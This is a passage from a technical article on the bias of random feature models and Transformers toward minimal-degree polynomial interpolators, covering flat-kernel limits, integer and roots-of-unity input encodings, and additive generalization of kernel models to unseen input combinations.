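Sigmoid and softplus are smooth, but each lacks some of the powers that the theorem requires. The expansion of the sigmoid around zero is ½ + z/4 − z³/48 + …, with no z² term. A product of two inputs therefore first appears in the cubic term, with the offset as the third factor, so its coefficient is of the same order in the weights as that of a product of three inputs. If the target is x₁x₂ and x₃ is frozen at 1, a sigmoid model with tiny weights should split the target equally between x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. Softplus has a z² term but no z³ term, so the same problem first occurs between degrees 3 and 4, and neither problem can be detected with a constant target.

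### The older theory of flat kernels

Numerical analysts had studied nearly the same limit two decades earlier. With infinitely many features, the minimum-norm solution is a kernel interpolant whose kernel is the function K(x,y) above, with x and y now vectors. If the offset is treated as the weight on a constant input of 1, multiplying the weights and offsets by √ε has the same effect as shrinking all the inputs, including that constant, towards zero. So the kernel becomes wider and flatter relative to the data.

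The usual starting point was interpolation with radial basis functions, which places a copy of one function at each data point and weights the copies so that their sum, the interpolant, fits the data. Each copy's value depends only on the distance from its data point. As the functions widen, the copies become almost identical and the weights diverge. *Interpolation in the Limit of Increasingly Flat Radial Basis Functions*, by Driscoll and Fornberg, showed that the interpolant still usually converges to a polynomial. The paper proves that for one input variable, this is the lowest-degree polynomial through the data, under conditions on the Taylor coefficients of the radial function.

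Their exceptions resemble the ReLU exception. Suppose the data points 0 and 1 both have the value 1. If the radial function is zero at distance zero and its next coefficient is nonzero, the limit is x²+(1−x)² instead of the constant 1, so it falls to ½ halfway between the points. Schaback (2002) proved in *Multivariate Interpolation by Polynomials and Radial Basis Functions* that, in any number of dimensions, a limiting interpolant reproduces constants if the radial function is nonzero at distance zero.

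With several inputs, the limit can depend on the kernel even for the same data. In Schaback's example with four points in the plane, two standard kernels lead to different quadratic polynomials. Larsson and Fornberg (2003), in *Theoretical and computational aspects of multivariate interpolation*, give explicit criteria for the different types of limit. The same effect makes θ depend on the activation in a random feature model.

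The interpolant can also diverge as the kernel widens. Schaback analyses an example with five data points on a line in the plane. With multiquadrics, a common family of kernels, the interpolant grows without limit when evaluated away from the line. This is a frozen-input problem, with the line as the seen domain and the rest of the plane as the unseen domain. Fitting five points on a line generally requires a polynomial of degree 4, the same degree as the target x₂⁴ above.

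The kernel's smoothness also matters. In *Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit*, Barthelmé and Usevich (2019) study the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel values between data points. For an infinitely smooth kernel, the eigenvalues fall into groups, one for each degree, and with weights of variance ε the group for degree k shrinks like ε^k. For the exponential kernel, which has a sharp peak at distance zero, one eigenvalue stays large and the others all shrink at the same rate. The shifted ReLU similarly penalizes constants lightly and all other functions equally heavily. When a kernel has limited smoothness, the flat limit is a spline instead of a polynomial. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) also reports this for several inputs.

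The eigenvalues also determine how much small weights slow training, because gradient descent learns each component at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. At ε = 0.0025, learning each additional degree takes roughly 400 times as many steps, ignoring constant factors.

The eigenvalue results do not determine the learned function on the unseen domain. They require the monomials up to a given degree to be linearly independent on the data points, and a frozen input violates this because x₁ equals the constant 1 at every data point. One can drop x₁ and apply the results to the remaining inputs, but they then describe the function only on the seen domain.

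The Gaussian kernel avoids these difficulties. Schaback proved that its flat limit exists for every finite set of data points and equals an interpolant that de Boor and Ron describe in *Computational aspects of polynomial interpolation in several variables* (1990). They assign the exponential function e^(θ·x) to each data point θ. From every linear combination of these exponentials, they keep only the lowest-degree nonzero part of the power series, and they interpolate with the resulting polynomials. For example, two data points θ and θ′ give the constant 1 and the linear function (θ−θ′)·x. If both points have the same first coordinate, this linear function does not depend on x₁.

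This interpolant has the properties that Theorem 4.2 leaves open. De Boor, in *On the error in multivariate polynomial interpolation*, gives a short proof that no polynomial fitting the same data has a lower degree. If the target is x₁x₂ and at least one factor equals 1 at every training point, the interpolant must therefore be x₁+x₂−1, provided the points do not all lie on one line. De Boor and Ron also show that the interpolant is constant in every direction perpendicular to the smallest flat surface containing the data, so it ignores a frozen input. For the target x₂²+x₂+1 with x₁ frozen, it recovers the target as long as x₂ takes at least three values in training.

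A random feature model with features cos(w·x+b), where w is normally distributed and b is uniform over a full circle, has a Gaussian kernel in the limit of infinitely many features. If the weights w then shrink while b keeps its full range, the minimum-norm solution on any finite seen domain approaches the interpolant of de Boor and Ron. In that limit, the model would have the lowest possible degree, and a frozen input would not affect its output.

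## Integer inputs

When inputs take three or more numerical values and the first-layer weights have their usual size, models do not reliably learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. In 2024, Pushkin and colleagues found that a random feature model learned a linear function where a constant would fit, and that a Transformer learned a degree-4 function where a linear one would fit. The random-feature result can be explained exactly by an effect that very small weights suppress and that cannot occur with two-valued inputs.

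### A small problem with an extra penalty

The sparse regime, with many inputs and a target that depends on only a few of them, is closely related to the small-weight regime. Suppose the target depends on k of the d inputs, and that in training these k inputs vary independently of the others. Pushkin and colleagues hold the k relevant inputs fixed and average the squared error over the ignored ones. The target does not change during this averaging, so the result splits into the squared error of the model's mean output and the variance of its output:

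loss = ½ · average of (target − mean output)² + ½ · average of (variance of the output),

where both averages run over the relevant inputs.

The squared-error term describes a regression problem with only k inputs. The weights on those inputs still have variance 1/d, so for large d the problem is in the small-weight regime with ε = 1/d. Averaging over the ignored inputs also smooths the activation. For example, with the activation (1+z)² and standard normal inputs, each feature gains a constant equal to the sum of its squared weights on the ignored inputs. If the squared-error term were the whole loss, the minimum-norm solution would approach the lowest possible degree as d grows, as it does when the weights shrink directly.

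The variance term penalizes any change in the output that the ignored inputs cause. It equals ½aᵀΛa, where a holds the output weights and each entry of Λ is the covariance between two features as the ignored inputs vary. For a model to fit perfectly, this term must be zero, so everything containing an ignored input must cancel when the features are combined. On bits, this requirement makes fitting no harder, because the coefficients that must cancel are uncorrelated with the ones the model needs. With more values per input, it can make fitting much harder, and more so for some degrees than for others.

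### Why a constant becomes expensive

The simplest failure has the target 1, with x₁ frozen at 1 and the activation (1+z)². The minimal-degree interpolator is the constant 1, and the target never varies at all. Pushkin and colleagues prove in their Example 5.3 that if every other input takes at least three values, the model instead approaches

3/5 + (2/5)x₁

as the number of features and then the number of inputs go to infinity.

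The reason lies in the coefficients of a single feature, (1 + b + w·x)².

| Term | Its coefficient in one feature |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1+b)² |
| xⱼ | 2(1+b)wⱼ |
| xⱼ² | wⱼ² |
| xᵢxⱼ | 2wᵢwⱼ |

The offset b is small, so the constant term (1+b)² is close to 1 in every feature. The d squared weights wⱼ² average 1/d each, so they also add up to about 1. Each feature's constant term is therefore nearly equal to the sum of the coefficients of its squared inputs. The target does not depend on the squared inputs, so the output weights must make them cancel, and this also cancels nearly all of the constant.

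The model can build a constant only from the difference between the two quantities,

(1+b)² − (w₁²+…+w_d²) ≈ 2b − (w₁²+…+w_d² − 1).

The variance of b is 1/d, so 2b has a mean square of 4/d. The sum of d squared weights has a variance of about 2/d, so the difference has a mean square of about 6/d. For x₁, the coefficient 2(1+b)w₁ has a mean square of about 4/d. Cancellation does not reduce this, because changing the sign of w₁ reverses the coefficient's sign and leaves the squared terms unchanged.

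As before, the penalty on a squared coefficient is one divided by the mean square, which gives d/6 for the constant and d/4 for x₁. If the model learns u + vx₁, a perfect fit requires u + v = 1. Minimizing u²d/6 + v²d/4 under this constraint gives u and v in the ratio 6 to 4, so u = 3/5 and v = 2/5. The model could also use an x₁² term, but its penalty is of order d², so its coefficient goes to zero as d grows. At x₁ = −1, the limiting function outputs 1/5 instead of 1.

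When the inputs are ±1 bits, their squares equal 1, so the squared terms become part of the constant term and no squared inputs are left to cancel. The constant term becomes (1+b)² + w₁² + … + w_d², or about 2.

| Values per input | Mean square for the constant | Mean square for x₁ | Coefficient of x₁ in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (±1) | about 4 | about 4/d | 0 |
| Three or more | about 6/d | about 4/d | 2/5 |

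When the inputs are bits, the advantage of degree 0 over degree 1 grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. But when each input can take three or more values, the advantage is a factor of 1.5 for any d.

The limiting behavior appears even with few inputs. With 1,024 features and 15 standard normal inputs besides the frozen one, the trained model had a constant of 0.624 and a coefficient of 0.374 on x₁. The same calculation for exactly 15 inputs and unlimited features gives 0.61 and 0.39. Pushkin and colleagues also used integer inputs from −2 to 2, and the model again learned a linear function.

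### The last bit of error

The failure depends on fitting the data almost exactly. Suppose every output weight has the same value, chosen to give the right average output. With many features, the model then computes roughly

½ + ½ · (mean of the squared inputs).

For 15 normal inputs this stays near 1, with a mean squared error of about 0.03, and it hardly depends on x₁. The squares of the output weights sum to only 1/4. To remove the remaining error, the model has to cancel the squared inputs, which raises that sum to about d/10, or 1.5 for 15 inputs. Gradient descent finds something close to the equal-weight solution early on, so a model that stopped training then would seem to have learned the constant.

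The same calculation shows how the two regimes fit together. If the weights and offset have variance ε, then for large d and small ε the coefficient of x₁ is about

2dε / (1 + 4dε).

At the standard size, ε = 1/d, this equals 2/5. It approaches zero when ε is much smaller than 1/d, in agreement with the theorem for very small weights. Cancelling the squared inputs leaves the constant with a mean square of about 2/d + 4ε, which stays above 2/d however small the weights are. The coefficient of x₁ has a mean square of about 4ε, so the advantage of degree 0 grows without limit as the weights shrink.

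In the small-weight experiment with 15 inputs, ε was 0.0009, and the formula gives a coefficient of 2.6%. The measured coefficient was 0.1% ± 0.3%. Incomplete training probably explains the difference. With weights that small, the squared inputs contribute so little error that gradient descent would take a very long time to remove them.

### Other activations

Pushkin and colleagues repeated the constant-target experiment with standard weights and several common activations.

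| Activation | Learned constant | Learned coefficient of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| Softplus | 0.789 | 0.208 |
| Shifted ReLU (ReLU minus 1) | 0.782 | 0.217 |
| (1+z)² | 0.624 | 0.374 |
| ReLU | 0.564 | 0.431 |

With very small weights, every activation here except ReLU gave the constant. With standard weights, only the sigmoid does.

The sigmoid probably succeeds because of its shape. Apart from its value of ½ at zero, it is an odd function, so squared inputs appear in a feature only through the offset. Their coefficients are as often positive as negative, which makes them uncorrelated with the constant. Cancelling them therefore does not shrink the constant, whose mean square stays at about 1/4. With 15 inputs, the coefficient of x₁ has a mean square of about 0.003. The ratio of these two mean squares predicts a learned coefficient of about 1%, close to the 0.7% in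 the table.

With ReLU, the offset again acts like the weight on another input fixed at 1. With unlimited features and a perfect fit, the model would therefore split the constant equally between the offset and x₁.

Polynomial activations did worse. Pushkin and colleagues also tried (1+z)²−1, z+z², (1+z)³ and (1+z)⁴, and none produced the constant. They conclude that polynomial activations probably fail in general in this regime.

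With the activation (1+z)⁴, the learned degree can exceed the minimum by more than one. A model with 15 inputs and 300,000 features learned a quadratic function of x₁, although the target was still the constant 1. Pushkin and colleagues conjecture that activations of higher degree can make the gap arbitrarily large.

A rough calculation supports this. The constant term of a feature is now (1+b)⁴, and the terms that must cancel include those in xⱼ² and xᵢ²xⱼ², with coefficients proportional to (1+b)²wⱼ² and wᵢ²wⱼ². Subtracting suitable multiples of these from the constant term leaves

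((1+b)² − (w₁²+…+w_d²))²,

the square of what remained with the activation (1+z)². Its mean square is of order 1/d², the same order as for the coefficient of x₁². A constant is then no cheaper, in powers of d, than a quadratic.

### Products still become sums

The bias persists for some targets. Pushkin and colleagues trained random feature models on x₁x₂ with real-valued inputs, where x₁ or x₂ equalled 1 in every training example. The minimal-degree interpolator is x₁+x₂−1, as it is for binary inputs. The models had 15 inputs, 40,000 features and weights of standard size.

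| Activation | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −0.952 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.042 |
| Shifted ReLU | −0.957 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.039 |
| Softplus | −0.975 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.022 |
| Sigmoid | −1.013 | 0.996 | 0.996 | −0.001 |

The leakage is at most about 4%, even for ReLU, which had divided the constant target almost evenly.

The penalties for (1+z)² show how both results can hold. Cancelling the squared inputs raises the penalty on a constant to about that of a linear term, of order d, but a product of two inputs still has a penalty of d²/4. The sum x₁+x₂−1 has one constant and two linear terms, so its total penalty is d/6 + d/4 + d/4 = 2d/3. The leakage is then 8/(3d+8), which is 15% for 15 inputs and tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. So this activation gives the wrong choice between degrees 0 and 1, but the same choice between degrees 1 and 2 as on bits.

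### A Transformer on three values

There is no such calculation for Transformers, only experiments. Pushkin and colleagues used 15 inputs, each −1, 0 or 1, and the target x₁x₂, with the same restriction that every training example has x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1. They trained an encoder-only Transformer with 12 layers, six attention heads and vectors of size 64, using 256 fresh random examples from the seen domain at each step.

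With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the coefficients fluctuated for the first half of training and then settled abruptly near

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

This function has degree 4, the highest possible for two inputs with three values each, because any power of an input above the square can be rewritten using lower powers. The next table lists the function's values on all nine input pairs.

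| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Target x₁x₂ | Minimal degree x₁+x₂−1 | Degree-4 function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | no | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | no | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The calculation in the table shows that the degree-4 function equals the smaller of the two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), in every row. Pushkin and colleagues give only the polynomial, without this description. They call convergence to exactly that polynomial a hypothesis, because the measured coefficients come close to ±½ without reaching it.

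The measured coefficients support reading the learned function as the minimum of x₁ and x₂. Those of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are within 0.001 of ½, those of x₁², x₂² and x₁²x₂² are −0.480, −0.481 and 0.484, and the constant is −0.020. These give outputs within 0.01 of −1 on three of the unseen pairs and −0.02 at (0, 0), where the minimum is 0. The small error at (0, 0) accounts for nearly all of the coefficients' departure from ±½.

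If the four unseen pairs count equally, min(x₁, x₂) has a GOTU error of 1.5, compared with 6.25 for x₁+x₂−1. The Transformer has still not learned multiplication, since it outputs −1 for (−1)×(−1).

"Return the smaller input" is a simple rule by most standards, yet it has the highest degree available, so degree is a poor measure of simplicity here. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broadly applicable measure as still elusive. It proposes fitting polynomials to a network's outputs along paths between data points and using the effective degree of the fit as the measure. Along a straight line, the minimum of two inputs consists of at most two straight pieces, which a low-degree polynomial can approximate fairly well. A measure of this kind could therefore rate the minimum as simple even though its exact formula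 has degree 4.

On bits, the minimum is the logical AND, which a Transformer learned in the earlier counterexample with 20 relevant inputs. For two bits, the minimum equals ½x₁x₂ + ½(x₁+x₂−1), so its leakage is one half. Abbe and colleagues' Transformers leaked far less than this on x₁x₂, so a general preference for the minimum would not explain their results. The Transformers retrained in 2026 came closer to one half, with an estimated leakage of 41%.

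### How firm is the contrast with bits?

With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, at which a Transformer had learned the minimal-degree interpolator on bits, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, so the run does not show what the model would eventually have learned. The coefficient of x₁x₂ was already substantial and seemed likely to become the largest. If it did, the model would not learn the minimal-degree interpolator even in the looser sense that low-degree terms outweigh the rest.

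The experiments with bits and integers also differ in more than the number of input values. Abbe and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below a threshold, whereas Pushkin and colleagues continued until the coefficients were stable and used a Transformer with vectors a quarter as large. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that early stopping or a lower learning rate may strengthen the bias, but leave this to later work. In the random feature model, stopping early would hide the failure. Training a Transformer on bits for equally long would show whether early stopping hides a failure there too.

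One Transformer run did reach the minimal degree. The model learned the constant and ignored x₁ when the target was 1, x₁ was frozen at 1, and inputs ranged from −2 to 2. The random feature model with activation (1+z)² failed on this task. The Transformer's success is weak evidence for a general bias because its final layer can output a constant without using any of the inputs.

### The integers as labels

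A random feature model multiplies its inputs by weights, so their numerical values matter. The Transformer appears to treat its inputs as symbols instead. Pushkin and colleagues describe an input embedding layer that encodes each token from the discrete alphabet, and such a layer is normally a lookup table with one trainable vector per symbol. The network then receives three initially unrelated vectors for −1, 0 and 1, without their order or spacing, and the numerical values affect training only through the target.

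In that case the degree of the learned function depends partly on the experimenter's choice of labels. Relabeling the symbols −1, 0 and 1 as 0, 1 and 3, while keeping the required outputs the same, would not change training. But each symbol's old value is a quadratic function of its new label, so the target now has degree 4 instead of 2, and the lowest-degree interpolator has degree 2 instead of 1. On bits, the degree is the same for any two distinct labels, because a linear function can always convert one pair of labels into another.

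The failure in the three-valued experiment does not depend on the labels, though. The minimum has degree 4 whichever three distinct real numbers stand for the symbols. To see this, let p equal 1 for the symbols 0 and 1 and equal 0 for the symbol −1, and let q equal 1 only for the symbol 1. Then

min(x₁, x₂) = −1 + p(x₁)p(x₂) + q(x₁)q(x₂).

As a function of the label, p has degree 2, because it takes the same value at two labels and a different value at the third, which a straight line cannot do. The coefficient of the term containing both labels squared is the square of p's leading coefficient plus the square of q's quadratic coefficient. This sum is positive, so the term never disappears. A function that adds the two old values and subtracts 1 always fits the training data with degree 2 or less. The Transformer therefore did not learn a minimal-degree function under any real-valued labelling.

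### What else could guide the Transformer

Pushkin and colleagues leave open what governs generalization on such inputs if minimal degree does not. In the final version of their paper, they ask whether the set of outputs seen in training or the influence of individual inputs matters. In another version, they mention the influence of nearby training examples.

The table of nine pairs fits two of these suggestions. All the learned outputs are −1, 0 or 1, the values that occur in training, whereas x₁+x₂−1 goes down to −3. Copying the answer of the nearest seen pair also gives the minimum, if distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two inputs. For example, (−1, 0) is one step from the seen pair (−1, 1), whose answer is −1, and two steps from (1, 0), whose answer is 0.

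Copying the nearest pair's output requires the symbols to have an order, which a lookup table does not supply. If distance were the number of symbols that differ, (−1, 0) would be equally close to (−1, 1) and (1, 0), so copying would not favor −1 over 0. The network could learn an order from the target, because the correct output is x₂ whenever x₁ is 1.

The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from a preference for the minimum of the two inputs, which fits the training data only because 1 is the largest input value. With inputs from −2 to 2 and the same restriction, the minimum would no longer fit, because the seen pair (1, 2) has the answer 2 and the minimum is 1. At the unseen pair (2, 2), the true product is 4, the minimal-degree interpolator gives 3, and copying the nearest seen pair gives 2. Pushkin and colleagues used these inputs only with the constant target, so they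 did not make this comparison.

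## Roots of unity and other encodings

On integer inputs, a random feature model with weights of the usual size can lose its bias toward low-degree functions because the coefficients of different terms are correlated. Pushkin and colleagues proved that the bias returns if the same symbols are encoded as roots of unity, which are evenly spaced around a circle in the complex plane, instead of as integers.

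Let ω = e^(2πi/n), the point one n-th of the way around the unit circle. The symbols 0, 1, …, n−1 become 1, ω, ω², …, ω^(n−1), which are the n-th roots of unity. For n = 2, these are 1 and −1, which encode the bits 0 and 1. For n = 3, they are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Multiplying two roots adds their angles, so the product x₁x₂ encodes the sum of the two labels modulo n.

Since xⁿ = 1 for every symbol, powers above n−1 repeat lower ones. Every complex-valued function of d such inputs is a unique weighted sum of the n^d monomials whose exponents run from 0 to n−1. This is the discrete Fourier transform, and for n = 2 it reduces to the Fourier–Walsh expansion. The degree of a monomial is the sum of its exponents, so x₁² and x₁x₂ both have degree 2.

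### Theorem 6.1

The model has the same form as before but uses complex numbers throughout. The real and imaginary parts of each first-layer weight and offset are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d. As the number of features and then the number of inputs go to infinity, the minimum-norm solution loses every term above the lowest degree that fits the seen domain (Theorem 6.1). The result requires the target and the missing region to meet the same sparsity conditions as in the theorem for bits.

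The proof follows the one for bits, with a rotation in place of a sign change. Each feature is σ(w̄₁x₁ + … + w̄_d x_d + b), where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. Multiplying both w₁ and x₁ by ω leaves w̄₁x₁ unchanged, because conjugation reverses the rotation of w₁. Multiplying only w₁ by ω therefore has the same effect on the feature as multiplying x₁ by ω^(−1), so it multiplies the feature's coefficient on any monomial containing x₁^j by ω^(−j).

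If two monomials have different exponents of x₁, say j and j′, the correlation between their coefficients is the average of one coefficient times the conjugate of the other. Rotating w₁ multiplies this average by ω^(j′−j), which is not 1. But a complex normal variable has the same distribution after any rotation, so the average cannot change and must therefore be zero.

With real weights on integer inputs, the only rotation available is a half-turn, from w₁ to −w₁. This multiplies the coefficient of x₁^j by (−1)^j, so it separates odd powers from even ones but cannot separate x₁² from the constant. With the activation (1+z)², for example, the coefficient of x₁² comes from w₁². This is correlated with the constant term when w₁ is real, but when w₁ is complex, w₁² is equally likely to point in any direction, so it averages to zero.

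The second half of the proof expands σ as a power series around zero and shows that a monomial of degree k has a penalty of order d^k, as it does for bit inputs. The comparison between interpolators then works as before.

Working out the leading constant gives a penalty of

j₁!·j₂!·…·j_d!·(d/2)^k / |σ^(k)(0)|²

for the monomial with exponents j₁, …, j_d, where σ^(k)(0) is the k-th derivative of the activation at zero. A repeated input costs somewhat more than different inputs of the same total degree. For (1+z)², the penalty is about d²/8 for x₁² and d²/16 for x₁x₂.

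These penalties also determine which interpolator the network learns when several share the lowest degree, a choice the theorem does not settle. With real inputs and very small weights, a network trained on the target x₂²+x₂+1 with x₁ fixed at 1 learned a function that depended on x₁. On roots of unity with n at least 3, that dependence gives no advantage, and the learned function approaches the target.

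The constant target, which failed on integers, now works too, though convergence is slow. Suppose the target is 1, x₁ is frozen at 1, n is 3 and the activation is (1+z)². The calculation for unlimited features gives these coefficients for x₁:

| Number of inputs d | Coefficient of x₁ on cube roots of unity |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 |

On integers, the same coefficient tends to 0.4.

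Pushkin and colleagues mention "some regularity condition" on the activation but do not state it in the theorem. The proof's expansion suggests that the activation should equal its power series at every complex number and have nonzero derivatives at zero for the degrees that matter. Polynomials such as (1+z)^k meet this condition up to degree k, and the exponential function meets it for every degree. The sigmoid does not, because it becomes infinite at some complex numbers. An activation that takes the real part of its input fails for a different reason, discussed below, which matters for practical encodings.

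The paper does not test the theorem experimentally, since all its experiments use real or integer inputs. Pushkin and colleagues leave open whether the encoding is useful in applications and suggest that the result may extend to mathematical groups other than the roots of unity.

### The product with three symbols

In one example, n = 3, the target is x₁x₂, and the training set consists of the five pairs, out of nine, in which x₁ or x₂ equals 1. As with bits, x₁+x₂−1 fits all five, and it is the only degree-1 polynomial that does. No constant fits them, so by the theorem, the model learns x₁+x₂−1.

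The error at any pair, the target minus this function, is (x₁−1)(x₂−1), and the squared error is |x₁−1|²·|x₂−1|². Both ω and ω² are at a squared distance of 3 from 1, so the squared error is 9 on all four unseen pairs, compared with 16 on bits.

Rounding the output to the nearest symbol does not rescue it. In terms of labels, the target is addition modulo 3:

| Unseen labels | Correct sum modulo 3 | Learned output | Nearest label |
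|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2ω−1 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 2ω²−1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2, in either order | 0 | −2 | 1 and 2 tie |

For general n, averaging over the unseen pairs gives a GOTU error of (2n/(n−1))². The error falls from 16 at n = 2 to 9 at n = 3 and about 4.8 at n = 12, and approaches 4 as n grows. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 for every n.

The error varies widely around this average. On a 12-hour clock, adding one hour to one hour gives a squared error of only 0.07, and the symbol nearest the output is the correct one. Adding six hours to six gives an error of 16, the same as with bits. The learned function is a good approximation when both inputs are near 1 on the unit circle and a poor one on the far side.

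### Degree depends on the encoding

As the relabelling of integers showed, a function's degree depends on the numbers that represent its inputs. Suppose each of n symbols is represented by an nth root of unity, x. Both xⁿ and the product of x and its conjugate equal 1, so the conjugate is x^(n−1). The cosine of x's angle is half the sum of x and its conjugate, so for n at least 3 it has degree n−1 (11 on a 12-hour clock), even though it is only the symbol's horizontal position.

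Relabeling can also change which of two ordinary operations has the lower degree. Adding two labels modulo n corresponds to x₁x₂, which has degree 2, while subtracting the second from the first corresponds to x₁x₂^(n−1), which has degree n. Numbering the second input's symbols in the opposite direction would swap the two degrees without changing either task.

If integers a and b are encoded as x₁ = ω^a and x₂ = ω^b, then x₁x₂ encodes their sum modulo n, while ω^(ab) encodes their product. The Fourier coefficient of ω^(ab) on x₁^j·x₂^k is ω^(−jk)/n, so all n² monomials appear with coefficients of equal magnitude, up to degree 2(n−1). For n = 10, the last digit of a product therefore has degree 18, compared with 2 for the last digit of a sum.

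The lowest-degree answer can therefore be a different rule under each encoding. For example, suppose a network learns to multiply −1, 0 and 1 from examples in which at least one factor is 1. On integers, the lowest-degree interpolator is x₁+x₂−1. If 1, ω and ω² instead represent 0, 1 and −1 in both the inputs and the answer, ω stands for one, and the only interpolator of degree 1 is x₁+x₂−ω.

| Unseen pair | True product | Integer rule | Circle rule, read as the nearest symbol |
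|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 (either order) | 0 | −2 | 0 and −1 tie |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The result here depends on encoding the answers as well as the inputs. If the inputs go on the circle but the answers stay ordinary numbers, the penalties again lead to adding the two numbers and subtracting 1.

The input encoding can matter too, even for a function of one input. Suppose the training data gives the answers 0 and 1 for the symbols 0 and 1, and never includes the symbol 2. If the symbols are encoded as integers, the lowest-degree fit is a straight line, which gives 2 at the missing symbol. If they are encoded as cube roots of unity, the lowest-degree fit also has degree 1 but gives ω+1, or about 0.5+0.87i. If each symbol has its own coordinate, training never adjusts the weight on the missing symbol's coordinate. A model that can easily store a constant then predicts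 the average of the known answers, ½.

### Cosine and sine in an ordinary network

Practical circular encodings give a real-valued network the cosine and sine of each angle as two separate inputs. A first-layer unit then receives the real part of w̄x, which is half the sum of w̄x and its conjugate, wx^(n−1). Both x and x^(n−1) therefore appear at first order, and the network can use either as easily. Theorem 6.1 does not cover this case.

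Most of the argument still holds for roots of unity, and only the penalties change. Normal weights on a cosine-sine pair still have the same distribution after a rotation, so different monomials remain uncorrelated. For a suitable activation, the penalty on x^j grows like d to the power of j or n−j, whichever is smaller. This exponent is the frequency, the number of times the function goes around the circle as x goes around once. Such a random feature model would be biased toward low frequency, and the cosine would have the lowest frequency of any non-constant function.

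For addition modulo n, the two preferences agree when at least one label in every seen pair is 0. The functions with total frequency at most 1 are combinations of a constant and the cosine and sine of each angle. The only one that fits the seen pairs is again x₁+x₂−1, whose horizontal part is cos θ₁+cos θ₂−1.

### One-hot vectors and unseen combinations

A one-hot vector has one coordinate for each symbol, with a 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the rest. It doesn't represent any order or spacing among the symbols. Every function of a single symbol is linear in its one-hot vector, so the useful measure of degree is the number of input positions a term combines.

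*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) develops a theory for kernel models on such inputs. The theory requires the similarity of two inputs to depend only on the number of positions where their symbols match. One-hot vectors and bits meet this condition. The cosine-sine pairs for three symbols also meet it, because the corners of an equilateral triangle are all equally far apart. With four or more symbols, neighbours on the circle are closer than other symbols, so the condition fails. Random first-layer weights preserve the condition when the network is infinitely wide, so the theory also covers random feature models.

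Lippl and Stachenfeld leave whole combinations out of training, so their tests cover an unseen region. Theorem 4.2 states that the model's output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each group of the input's symbols that occurred together in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

A kernel model predicts by adding up its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. If inputs have two positions and the pair (a, b) never occurred in training, every training example matches it in only the first position, only the second, or neither. The total weight of the examples with a in the first position depends only on a, and the total for those with b in the second depends only on b, so the prediction must have the form f₁(a)+f₂(b), whatever the target was.

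Such a model cannot solve some tasks, even though it can fit any training data. For example, it cannot tell whether A and C belong to the same class, given that A matches B and B matches C. A sum of one value per item cannot be high for all matching pairs and low for all others. A kernel model can still order items, because it can give each item a rank and compare the ranks.

The theorem also helps interpret the Transformer that learned the minimum of two inputs with values −1, 0 and 1. A function of the form f₁(a)+f₂(b) has the same total on (0, 0) and (−1, −1) as on (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The minimum totals −1 on the first two pairs and −2 on the other two, so no kernel model with one-hot inputs could learn to output the minimum on those pairs. The Transformer probably used trainable vectors instead of one-hot ones, but Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that random representations also give additive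 predictions on average. The Transformer's success therefore suggests that its internal features changed substantially during training.

### Values stored in pairs

Even when a sum is the right answer, a kernel model may not recover it fully. Lippl and Stachenfeld study addition of hidden values, where the model sees every pair in which at least one symbol belongs to a chosen set of p symbols. If the values average zero, both over all symbols and over the chosen set, the prediction on an unseen pair is the correct sum multiplied by

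m = pS / (1+(p−2)S).

Here S measures how strongly the model represents one symbol by itself. S is ½ when the model represents only single symbols and smaller when it also represents pairs.

The formula follows from the minimum-norm rule. To fit a symbol's value v, the model can store part of it with the symbol and the rest with each of the p training pairs that contain it. Splitting the value this way gives a smaller sum of squared weights than storing it all in one place. A new pair lacks the part stored with the training pairs, so the model's prediction is too small. With S = 0.4, the model predicts 67% of the correct sum for p = 1, 80% for p = 2 and 89% for p = 4.

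Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In the experiments on bits, leakage through the remaining product term moved the answer toward the target x₁x₂. Here the values stored in pairs don't affect new combinations, so predictions for those combinations shrink toward zero. The random-feature penalties suggest that adding irrelevant inputs would reduce the effect, since extra inputs raise the penalty on terms that combine two positions relative to terms with one.

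Depth has the opposite effect. As the number of ReLU layers with random weights grows without limit, the model comes to represent only complete combinations. It then works as a lookup table and does not generalize to new combinations.

To test the theory on trained networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the symbols with pictures. They trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision Transformers on pairs of small photographs. An additive model predicted the networks' outputs on new combinations well. The outputs were compressed relative to the correct sums, but less so with larger training sets. With p = 4, they were compressed more when the test required values outside the training range, a difference the formula does not predict.

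In a harder task, a context symbol determined which of two features gave the answer. A kernel model can represent this rule because each feature appeared with each context in training. But in the version that left the most combinations out of training, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Many kernel models relied on that shortcut and got every unseen combination wrong. The trained image networks also scored below chance on this version, but above chance on the two easier ones. Both kinds of model can therefore fail to learn a rule that a kernel model can represent.

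### Angular embeddings on random held-out samples

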